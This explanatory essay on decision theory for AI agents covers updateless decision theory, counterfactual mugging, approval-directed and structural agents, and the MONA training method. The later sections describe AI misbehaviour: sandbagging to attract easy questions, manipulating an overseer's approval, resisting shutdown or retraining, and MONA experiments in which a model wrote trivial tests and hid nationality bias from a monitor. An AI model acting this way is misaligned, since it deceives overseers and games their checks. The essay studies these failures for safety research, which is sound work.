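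The result also depends on what the predictor predicts. If she predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the system cannot randomise in a way she doesn't foresee, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. One-boxing will have the higher average payoff in the system's records, so the system will learn to one-box. The same learning rule can therefore make a system behave like a causal agent when the predictor knows only its probabilities, and like an evidential agent when she predicts its action. Bell and colleagues consider the first setting more realistic for AI, since someone who has read a program's code may know its probabilities without being able to predict each random choice.

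Some systems never settle on a decision function. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's decision function and goes to whichever of two cities he expects the agent to be in. The only ratifiable decision function is to choose each city half the time. A system that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't do this, so it keeps switching between the cities. Systems whose choice probabilities change more gradually do settle in many such problems, but Bell and colleagues constructed one in which they don't.

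A system that evaluates whole decision functions one-boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is accurate enough. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with $10 or nothing in the opaque box and $1 in the other. Changing from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 2a − 1, where a is the predictor's accuracy, and costs $1. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected payoff when 10 × (2a − 1) > 1, or a > 0.55. Their agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it. They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so the experiment did not test whether it could learn to one-box from experience.

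Rewards can also come from an overseer who calculates the expected utility of each action. Oesterheld (2019) points out that this involves two decision theories, the one the agent uses to maximise its reward and the one the overseer uses to calculate it. Oesterheld then works out when each one describes the agent's behaviour.

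## Updateless decision theory and the choice of a whole decision function

An experimenter copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and puts them in separate rooms. Each copy learns its own number and has to answer A or B. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Most people would pair 1 with A and 2 with B, and hope the other copy did the same. In 2010 Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, noticed that the theory as it stood could not solve this problem. Dai fixed it by having the agent choose a whole decision function instead of a single answer.

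### The first version chooses one output

Dai had described the first version in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. It treats the agent as a program S, and the world as a larger program that runs S at one or more points. The input X contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and S has to return an output Y. The designer gives the agent a list of world programs it cares about and a utility function over their execution histories, which are complete records of what happens when they run. On receiving X, the agent takes three steps:

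1. For each possible output Y, it supposes that S returns Y on input X, and estimates how probable each execution history would then be.
2. It averages the utility of the histories, weighted by these probabilities.
3. It returns the output with the highest average.

Supposing that S returns Y on X affects every place where a world program runs S on X, as well as anything logically equivalent to S, such as an accurate simulation. Dai leaves the first step to a "mathematical intuition" whose workings are an open problem, much as Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to find the graph that functional decision theory needs.

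The theory is called updateless because the agent never revises the probabilities of the worlds after seeing X. Its choice can still depend on X, because it can ignore any world that never runs S on X and does not depend on S's output in any other way. Such a world contributes the same amount to the average whichever output the agent chooses. In one of Dai's examples, someone draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and the agent scores points for accurately stating the probability that the next ball is red. The best output is always the share of red balls among those left, so 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, and an agent that updated its beliefs would give the same answers.

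With the two copies, this procedure produces a tie between A and B. When copy 1 considers answering A, it needs to know what copy 2 would answer in that case. Suppose it concludes that copy 2 would also answer A. By symmetry, copy 2 would answer B if copy 1 did, so both options are worth nothing. If copy 1 instead concludes that copy 2 would answer B, then by symmetry copy 2 would answer A if copy 1 answered B, so both options are worth $10. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing, whereas tossing coins would earn each of them $5 on average.

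One could build into such an agent's mathematical intuition the assumption that copy 2 will answer B, whatever copy 1 does. Copy 1 would then see that only A pays. But then the person who wrote the intuition, not the decision theory, would have solved the problem.

### The second version chooses a map

In the second version, the agent sets its own number aside and compares every map from numbers to answers.

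| Map | Copy 1 answers | Copy 2 answers | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $10 |
| 4 | B | A | $10 |

Maps 3 and 4 tie, but the tie is harmless because both copies break it in the same way, say in favour of map 3. Copy 1 then looks up its number and answers A, and copy 2 looks up its own and answers B.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the second version as a formula. The expected utility of a map f is

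EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all execution histories E,

where M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the map f* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). Since the maximisation does not involve X, the agent can do it once and look up its answers from then on.

The repair relies on the copies having the same code and the same preferences. Two different programs might list the maps in different orders, so that one picks map 3 and the other map 4. If the experimenter labelled the agents ♠ and ♣, even two programs that wanted to cooperate might not agree on which label comes first. Dai concluded that if reasoning about logical connections isn't enough for an agent to coordinate with its own copy, it may not be enough to bring agents with different preferences to a fair outcome.

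Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares published it, resembles Dai's first version. Its formula intervenes on the decision function's output for the observation the agent actually has. With two copies, the agent would intervene on its answer to "1" and would need a graph showing what happens to the answer to "2", so it would face the same tie. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a formulation that chooses whole maps, and that this matters only in certain problems with several agents. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues treat the theory as choosing the whole map. The two forms agree in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on a single output.

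An agent that chooses a whole decision function is not necessarily updateless. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it could compare decision functions and still condition on its observations. Such an agent, after seeing the million in a transparent box, would take both boxes, just like an agent that compares actions.

### When comparing actions is enough

In most problems, comparing whole decision functions is unnecessary. Suppose a hiker can take a valley path, which is worth 10 if it is dry and 0 if it is flooded, or a hill path, which is worth 6 in any weather. The valley floods half the time. The hiker can first phone a warden who knows whether the valley is flooded, but phoning subtracts 1 from the payoff. A decision function specifies whether to phone and which path to take in each of three situations: the warden reports a dry valley, the warden reports a flood, or the hiker has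 not phoned. These four binary choices give 2⁴ = 16 decision functions.

Backward induction starts with the last choice and works towards the first. After a report of a dry valley, the valley path is worth 9 and the hill path 5. After a report of a flood, the hill path is worth 5 and the valley path −1. Without a call, the hill path is worth 6 and the valley path 5 on average. If the hiker will take the better path each time, phoning is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 and not phoning is worth 6, so the hiker should phone. Backward induction thus finds the best of sixteen decision functions by comparing four pairs of actions.

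To see why this works, write the expected utility of a decision function f as a sum over the histories h that can precede the last action:

EU(f) = Σ P(h) · E[u given h and the action f(h)]

P(h), the probability of reaching h, depends only on earlier actions. Each output f(h) appears in exactly one term, so picking the best action for each history separately also maximises the sum. The same argument then applies to the action before that. It needs two conditions:

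- The agent remembers everything, so each situation it can recognise corresponds to one history and arises at most once.
- The environment responds only to the agent's actions, so f(h) makes no difference unless h happens.

The two copies violate the memory condition, because neither copy's input includes the other's answer. If copy 2 could see copy 1's answer before giving its own, it would give the other answer, and comparing actions would solve the problem.

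Before any observation, choosing a map has at least as high an expected utility as conditioning on observations and then choosing an action. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an agent that chooses maps can always pick the one that conditions on every observation, but an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always act as the best map requires. Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that chooses maps, because it can pick a map that ignores the information. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes, because it would then take only one box and usually find it full.

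### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a problem in 1997 in which the agent's memory fails. A driver going home at night is on a road with two junctions that look the same. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second leads home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At each junction, the driver cannot remember whether there was an earlier one.

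The decision function therefore has only one possible input, "at a junction". If it always returns the same action, the driver gets 1 for driving on and 0 for turning off. The driver can do better by randomising. If p is the probability of driving on, the expected value is

p · (1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, so the best plan is to drive on two times in three. The value of this plan is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

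The puzzle begins when the driver carries out this plan and reaches a junction. The driver always reaches the first junction and reaches the second on two-thirds of trips, so the probability that this one is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. From the second junction, the expected value is 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. If the driver now reconsiders p, its value seems to be

3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p)

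This is 1.6 at p = 2/3 but reaches 1.8 at p = 1/3. The driver now wants to turn off much more often, even though their preferences haven't changed and they were always certain to reach a junction.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that this calculation changes p at both junctions at once, while a driver at one junction controls only what happens there. The driver should take the behaviour at the other junction as given, at 2/3. If this is the first junction, driving on is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. The two options at the present junction are then worth

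Driving on: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Turning off: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Driving on and turning off are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. No other value of p makes them equal. Driving on would be better if the driver usually turned off, and turning off would be better if the driver nearly always drove on.

This reply reconciles the plan with the action, but it doesn't make the two methods equivalent. Suppose there are three junctions, where turning off is worth 7, 0 and 22, and driving past all three is worth 2. A driver who always turns off gets 7. One who drives on half the time gets

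1/2 × 7 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × 22 + 1/8 × 2 = 6.5

Yet this second driver, taking the behaviour at the other junctions as given, also finds driving on and turning off equally good. A better plan exists, but it requires a change at every junction, so the driver can discover it by comparing decision functions but not by comparing actions.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent with a perfect memory can also lose by comparing actions, if the environment responds to what the agent would have done. Vladimir Nesov introduced the standard example, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed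 heads.

In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent disposed to pay ends up with an average of

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

and an agent disposed to refuse keeps its $100 either way. The disposition to pay is therefore worth an extra $4,950. The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If she is right with probability a about both kinds of agent, paying is worth 50 + 5,000a and refusing 5,100 − 5,000a, so paying is better whenever a is above 50.5 per cent.

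In the formula for backward induction, the output for heads now appears in two terms. Choosing to pay on heads costs $100 in the history where the coin lands heads, and earns $10,000 in the history where it lands tails, even though the agent never has to produce that output there. An agent that has updated on heads gives the tails history a probability of zero, so it refuses. The LessWrong page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse when they face the problem, but would see the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Both of Dai's versions pay. Only the output for heads matters here, so the agent does not need to compare whole maps, but it must still include the world where the coin landed tails in its calculation.

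The recommendation to pay the mugger is harder to accept than the recommendation to leave $1,000 in a transparent box, because the agent that pays knows it will get nothing for its $100, while an agent that one-boxes on seeing a million at least gets the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have an agent accept even larger losses. In their example, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret and cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of agents that would refuse. An agent that would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000, while one that would refuse loses an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. The agent therefore refuses even after receiving the threat, when refusing is certain to cost it $1,000,000. If the blackmailer's error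 rate were above 0.1 per cent, the agent would pay.

Causal agents that choose maps also refuse this kind of blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant in which they give in. The blackmailer makes her prediction from an old copy of the agent's source code. Nothing the agent now does to itself can physically affect that copy, so a causal agent sees no benefit in refusing and would not reprogram itself to refuse even if it could. An agent that takes logical dependence into account expects the copy to reach the same conclusion as it does, so it refuses.

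### The bomb

William MacAskill objects to this willingness to accept losses in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She left a note saying that she had predicted "right". Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict its behaviour again.

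Functional theory recommends the left box. An agent disposed to take it, whether or not it holds a bomb, will almost always find it empty and save $100. Such an agent dies in only one case in 10²⁴, so the disposition has the higher expected value unless the agent's life is worth more than $10²⁶. MacAskill considers this recommendation worse than any advice from causal or evidential theory, both of which recommend the right box here. He argues that it violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent certain of what each option will bring should take the option with the highest utility.

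Defenders of functional decision theory compare the agent who burns to a gambler who made a good bet and lost it at odds of a trillion trillion to one. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has no decision left to make, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it.

A better reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out choices that many people find sensible. In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift if it will pay her $1,000 in town. She can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the agent means to pay. If dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000, an agent that would pay loses the equivalent of $10,990 on average, and one that would not loses $990,000. Once in town, however, the agent is certain that paying will only make it $1,000 poorer. Anyone who accepts the principle must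 say that the agent should keep the money, unless it also cares about something like gratitude or honesty.

Some critics accept this kind of result. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends taking both transparent boxes. On this view, a pattern of behaviour can benefit an agent without every action in it being rational. MacAskill draws a similar distinction using an example from ethics. Rule-consequentialism judges sets of rules by their consequences, but judges an act by whether it conforms to the best rules, so the right act need not have the best consequences. Choosing a decision function first and then acting on it has the same structure. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating such choices as cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory, and argues that this gives the same recommendations and is less counterintuitive.

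The recommendation also depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill's story doesn't specify. It holds if the simulated agent saw a bomb and a note, because its reaction to them determined what the predictor did. If the simulated agent saw neither, a better decision function is to take the left box normally and the right box on seeing a bomb. The predictor will expect this agent to take the left box and will leave it empty. In the rare case where she makes a mistake, the agent sees the bomb, pays $100 for the right box, and survives.

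Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent that chooses maps acts as if it could not tell whether it was really observing something or was only part of someone's prediction. Suppose it really cannot tell, because the predictor runs a conscious simulation of it that also sees a bomb. If the agent is disposed to go left, the simulation always sees a bomb and the real agent almost never does, so an agent that sees one is almost certainly simulated, and going left will keep the real box empty. If the agent is disposed to go right, both see a bomb. The agent then has an even chance of being real, and going left would risk its life to save $100. Each disposition seems correct to an agent that already has it, as with the plans at the three junctions, and only a comparison of whole decision functions favours one over the other.

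Anyone who saw such a bomb would also have good reason to doubt the story about the predictor. Suppose there was a one in 10,000 chance from the start that someone would put a bomb on the left whatever the agent was disposed to do, and that the agent's life is worth $10 million. A disposition to go left then costs $1,000 on average and saves only about $100, so an updateless agent goes right. MacAskill can rule out such doubts by stipulation, and the objection then still has force for anyone who thinks that accepting certain death to save $100 is irrational in every possible case. But because of these doubts, an updateless agent would rarely go left in practice after seeing a bomb there.

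### Which beliefs, and whose?

Counterfactual mugging shows how much depends on the agent's prior. Let h be the prior probability of heads. Paying is better if (1 − h) × $10,000 is more than h × $100, that is, if h is below 100/101. Someone who designs the agent before the toss will want it to pay. Someone who designs it after seeing the coin land heads has h = 1 and will want it to refuse. Both use the same formula for the best map, which doesn't specify which moment's beliefs to use. A comment beneath *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes that the agent should return whatever its creator, given enough time and computing power, would have put in a table of the best output for every input. This settles on the moment of the agent's creation, but makes the agent's behaviour depend on what its creator happened to know.

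The difficulty grows if the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of π and asks for $100 if the digit is even. An agent that has not calculated the digit can treat it as a fair coin. An agent that has calculated it can pay only by going back to a state of ignorance about arithmetic. Ordinary probability theory has no such state, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Even with a theory of logical uncertainty, the agent would have to decide how much of its own thinking to disregard. If it disregards too little, it still knows the digit and refuses to pay, but if it disregards too much, it has to choose a map before it has worked out which maps are good.

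The number of maps is an obstacle for any real agent. A level-crossing keeper who hears or doesn't hear a bell on 20 occasions, and then acts once, can be in 2²⁰ (about a million) situations. With two possible actions, the number of maps is 2 to the power of about a million. Dai describes the search through all outputs as a simplification, and suggests for the urn that the agent could generate random maps, calculate their average scores and keep the best. An agent could also work out only the output it needs at the moment, as in the first version. This takes far less computation, but it brings back the tie between the two copies.

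Choosing a decision function also assumes that there is a fact about where that function runs. MacAskill doubts this, and imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator computes a different function if the sign means the same abroad as it does here, and the same function if the sign means the opposite, but its physical process is identical either way. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm is likewise a matter of interpretation, which would leave the theory's advice indeterminate. One possible response is that anyone who believes minds are computations already needs an account of which physical processes carry out which computations. That account would have to be quite selective, since most existing ones imply that a single process carries out many computations.

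## Agents that value their own decision function

An updateless agent chooses between whole decision functions, but the updateless agents described so far valued ordinary things such as money. An agent could also value the decision function itself. The level-crossing keeper, for example, wants to be someone who follows the bell, whatever the consequences. Xu and Hubinger call actions, observations, environment states and internal states "consequential", and the functions that connect them "structural". What an agent values can be consequential or structural, and so can what it chooses between, which gives four kinds of agent.

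| The agent values | It chooses between actions | It chooses between decision functions |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | A keeper who wants traffic to flow safely and decides after each ring or silence what to do | An updateless agent that wants money and adopts a decision function that takes one box |
| Its own decision function | A keeper who wants to go on following the bell and locks out anyone who might retrain them | A keeper who wants to follow the bell and therefore follows it |

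Xu and Hubinger call the agent in the top left "purely consequential" and the one in the bottom right "purely structural".

The two keepers in the bottom row want the same thing but pursue it differently. The keeper who chooses between actions treats their future decision function as something that present actions can protect or damage. Xu and Hubinger give the example of an agent that rewrites its own source code. They expect such an agent to take over the world if it is far-sighted, to secure its preferred decision function. The purely structural keeper works out which decision function is best and then takes the action it outputs, without considering the consequences.

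In the top row, Xu and Hubinger say that the two agents behave identically if the environment responds only to actions. The agents also need a good memory for this to hold, as the absent-minded driver problem shows.

### What the formula leaves out

Let C be a Cartesian world model, which describes everything except the agent's decision function, and let C + decide be the same model with a decision function added. A purely structural agent has a utility function U that assigns a number to each completed model. It adopts

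decide* = argmax U(C + decide), taken over all functions from internal states to actions

and in internal state i it takes the action decide*(i).

The formula also works for an agent that values consequences. U is then the total discounted utility of the environment states that the completed model produces when run forward. Xu and Hubinger represent updateless decision theory this way, but call it a "pseudo-example" because C stays the same whichever decision function the agent considers.

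In Newcomb's problem, C includes a fixed probability that the opaque box is full. An agent that follows the formula therefore takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, even though it chooses between whole decision functions. For the agent to take one box, the model would need something like the arrow that MacDermott and colleagues draw from the decision function to the prediction. Xu and Hubinger consider it an open problem to construct completed models in which predictors and copies change along with the decision function.

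The same omission limits what a structural agent can usefully value. An agent could assign utility to the function that produces its observations, but within the model, its choice of decision function doesn't affect how observations are produced. So a keeper who valued only having a reliable bell would be indifferent between all four decision functions.

### Approval of actions and approval of decision functions

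Xu and Hubinger hope that structural agents will be safer than consequential ones, and they illustrate this with agents that seek a human overseer's approval.

Suppose an assistant can send its overseer a report, which she would rate 6 out of 10. If it adds a speech about being conscious and deserving a reward, she would be moved to give it a 9. An agent that chooses the action with the highest resulting approval will add the speech. Now suppose the assistant instead adopts the decision function that the overseer most approves of. She rates "write the report" 7 and "write the report and add a speech that plays on my sympathy" 1. The speech no longer helps, because she is judging the practice of making such speeches without having just heard one.

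The incentive to manipulate also depends on how much counts as one action. If each action is a single word, no action can much manipulate the person judging it, but she has to judge every word by where the text is heading. Whole speeches are easier to judge but also more persuasive.

An overseer who rates decision functions would give overt manipulation a low rating, but she could still approve a decision function that looks safe and isn't. She also has to learn something about a proposal to judge it, and whatever she learns changes her state of mind. In a companion post, *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger conclude that no one can completely separate an action from the approval it receives. They adapt an example from Richard Ngo in which an agent plans to write a novel containing propaganda in favour of AI. If the overseer reads the propaganda, it may persuade her to approve. If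 she doesn't read it, she can't predict how the novel will affect its readers. She could reject everything she can't judge, but that would limit the agent to actions with obvious and immediate benefits.

The overseer might also approve a decision function that collects as much approval as possible over time, and an agent with this function would resist being switched off. Xu and Hubinger therefore think the approved function, like a base utility function, has to be short-sighted.

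### A structural agent that behaves like a short-sighted one

A purely structural agent that values its decision function behaves exactly like a short-sighted agent that values pairs of internal states and actions. The example of the keeper, who remembers either a ring or silence and can lower or raise the barrier, shows this. Suppose a structural keeper assigns 7 to "follow the bell", 5 to "always lower", 1 to "always raise" and 0 to "defy the bell". It adopts "follow the bell".

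A short-sighted keeper will behave the same way if they assign a value of 1 to each pair that matches "follow the bell" and 0 to every other pair and to everything at later steps.

| Internal state | Lower | Raise |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers a ring | 1 | 0 |
| Remembers silence | 0 | 1 |

After a ring, the short-sighted keeper assigns 1 to lowering the barrier and 0 to raising it, and so lowers it. After silence, the values are swapped and the keeper raises it. The two keepers therefore act alike in both states. The construction works for whichever decision function has the highest value, because one can always assign 1 to each pair of state and action that matches it.

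The converse construction starts with a short-sighted keeper who assigns 3 to lowering after a ring, 1 to raising after a ring, 0 to lowering after silence and 2 to raising after silence. The structural utility of a decision function is defined as the sum of the values of its two state-action pairs. "Follow the bell" gets 3 + 2 = 5, "always lower" gets 3 + 0 = 3, "always raise" gets 1 + 2 = 3, and "defy the bell" gets 1 + 0 = 1. Each output affects only one term, so the best decision function contains the best action for each state. A structural keeper with these utilities therefore does what the short-sighted keeper does.

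The proof depends on the keeper being short-sighted. With these numbers, the keeper can get 3 each time the bell rings but only 2 each time it stays silent, so a far-sighted keeper would try to make it ring more often.

Xu and Hubinger describe the two agents as behaviourally identical but mechanistically distinct. The mechanism can still affect behaviour if the available options change. Suppose a structural keeper values consistency, and assigns 10 to "always lower", 9 to "always raise" and 0 to the other two functions. The equivalent short-sighted keeper prefers lowering in both states. Then a fault in the lever makes it impossible to lower the barrier after silence. The structural keeper switches to "always raise", the best function still available. The short-sighted keeper must now raise the barrier after silence but still lowers it after a ring, because the fault doesn't affect that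 comparison, and so follows the bell. No fixed table of values for state-action pairs could make a short-sighted keeper match the structural one both before and after the fault.

The equivalence therefore holds for a fixed set of options, and within that set no test of behaviour can show which kind of agent one has. This makes it hard to train a structural agent, because rewarding an agent for having an approved decision function looks the same, from the outside, as rewarding it for bringing about situations in which its actions win approval. Xu and Hubinger think training would have to reward what happens inside the agent, which would require better tools for inspecting it. Knowing that an agent is short-sighted does not rule out harmful behaviour either, since *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that any sequence of actions, even a harmful one, fits some short-sighted utility function.

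### Attracting easy questions

A structural agent often has to measure how close its decision function is to a target. Xu and Hubinger's example imitates HCH, an idealised adviser consisting of a person who can consult copies of the same arrangement, each of which can consult further copies. The agent reads questions from a terminal and types answers. Its utility is

U(decide) = −E[KL(HCH(i) ‖ decide(i))]

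where the average is over questions i drawn from a distribution P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they separate. If HCH would say yes 90 per cent of the time and the agent says yes half the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Xu and Hubinger's printed formula lacks the minus sign, so taken literally it rewards the worst possible imitation.

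Even with the minus sign, this measure barely penalises some dangerous behaviour. Suppose an agent imitates HCH perfectly 99 per cent of the time, but otherwise gives an answer that HCH would never give and that might be catastrophic. Its divergence is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01.

The distribution P causes a different difficulty, which Xu and Hubinger call the input distribution problem. People's questions depend on what they think the agent can answer, just as their web searches depend on what they expect a search engine to find. Suppose the agent has a divergence of 0.1 on easy questions and 2 on hard ones. Pretending to be incompetent raises its divergence on hard questions to 4 but discourages people from asking them. If hard questions become rare enough, pretending lowers the agent's average divergence.

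| The agent | Share of hard questions | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Does its best | 50% | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.05 |
| Pretends to be incompetent | 5% | 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.295 |

The agent gets a better score by hiding its abilities. If half the questions were hard whatever it did, hiding its abilities would raise its average divergence to 2.05, so it would do its best. The problem appears only when the agent takes into account how its decision function affects the questions it receives. An agent must consider this kind of effect to take one box in Newcomb's problem, so changing the formula so that the agent takes one box may also give it an incentive to hide its abilities.

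One remedy is to score the agent on its worst answer to any question, since that score doesn't depend on P. In this example, the worst divergence is 2 for the honest agent and 4 for the pretender. But this score gives real questions no more weight than gibberish that nobody would ever type.

A short-sighted agent can still reason about effects on its other instances. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 now and reduces its successor's reward by 10. An agent that cares only about its own reward may still refrain from pressing if it reasons that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does and so made the same choice. It would then get 1 − 10 = −9 by pressing and 0 by refraining. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at can reach the same conclusion. If pressing reduces the reward of every agent after step 1,000 by 10, it will refrain when it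 thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is one of them.

An agent in training might give up reward now to benefit later versions of itself. To avoid this, Xu and Hubinger consider a "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent always defects against its copies, takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. They also want the agent never to turn itself into another kind of agent. Causal decision theory fails this condition because a causal agent would reprogram itself if it expected to gain from it.

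### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The idea of building agents around approval goes back to Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014). In it, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur chooses between actions, not decision functions. Unlike the assistant that makes speeches, he maximises a hypothetical rating, so he gains nothing by persuading Hugh to approve afterwards.

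Arthur will act on an idea only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so he might miss a brilliant chess move that Hugh would not appreciate. Christiano expects this limitation to be smaller than it seems. Hugh can hypothetically spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, with help from powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh can also rate the small steps in Arthur's reasoning, so that billions of approved steps add up to something Hugh could never have worked out himself.

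Christiano sees two main advantages in this design. First, Arthur will change his methods, or even his overseer, if Hugh would approve, whereas an agent with the wrong goal may resist correction. Second, mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly but will not work against him. Christiano adds in *Act based agents* that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed.

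Hugh's ratings still have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing under him, but believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to an unnecessary detour and 0 to a collapse, Arthur takes the detour.

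One of Christiano's biggest concerns is whether anyone can build an intelligent agent of this kind without introducing goals inside it. Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and might use a component that pursues accurate predictions as its own goal. Christiano proposes making the internal steps approval-directed too, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

*Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) defends the basic idea of approval-directed agents but rejects the methods Christiano later proposed for building them. Following Demski, Byrnes compares such an agent with one that uses its present utility function to judge a plan to change that function. Similarly, an approval-directed agent uses the present overseer to judge a plan to brainwash her, and she will object. Byrnes thinks people already do something similar. Someone who is proud of being honest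 because a person they admire values honesty will not usually lie to win that person's admiration.

Such a system would consider billions or trillions of plans, too many for a human to judge, so it needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and that substitute may be wrong. The substitute would also know only what the overseer knows, so it could not judge a plan in a field of science that she doesn't understand. Byrnes does not claim to have solved either problem.

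### Whose decision theory does the agent follow?

Christiano also hoped that approval would spare designers from committing an agent to one decision theory. Oesterheld shows when this works, assuming that the overseer rewards the agent with her estimate of the utility it has achieved. In Oesterheld's two versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. In one, the overseer sees how much money the agent got, and in the other she sees only which boxes it took.

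| The overseer sees | Her decision theory | A causal agent takes | An evidential agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Either | Both boxes | One box |
| Only the action | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Only the action | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |

If the overseer sees the money, her decision theory does not affect the reward. The agent has to decide for itself how to get the most money, so its own decision theory determines what it does.

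An overseer who sees only the agent's action has to estimate the money from it. An evidential overseer credits one-boxing with $900,000 and two-boxing with $101,000, while a causal overseer always credits two-boxing with $1,000 more than one-boxing. With either overseer, the agent's action directly causes its reward, so causal and evidential agents agree on how to get the most reward.

An overseer who wants to settle such questions herself should therefore assign the reward before she sees any results. This makes her estimates less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she bases the reward partly on the action and partly on its results, she has to make sure the agent's theory agrees with hers. Oesterheld's proof covers a single choice by an agent that has already learned how its world works, and leaves out logical connections between copies.

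### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Ratings given before the results are known are also central to MONA, a training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method resembles the short-sighted agent in the equivalence proof, except that an overseer supplies the values of the pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to a high total reward. MONA favours the action a that maximises

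r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

in the present state s, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can learn long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence its present approval, for example by misleading the person who gives that approval.

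The MONA paper compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and both methods used the same rewards, so only the planning horizon differed.

In the programming setting, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten runs of each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

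In the loan setting, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 over five runs. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. This agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the stated nationality.

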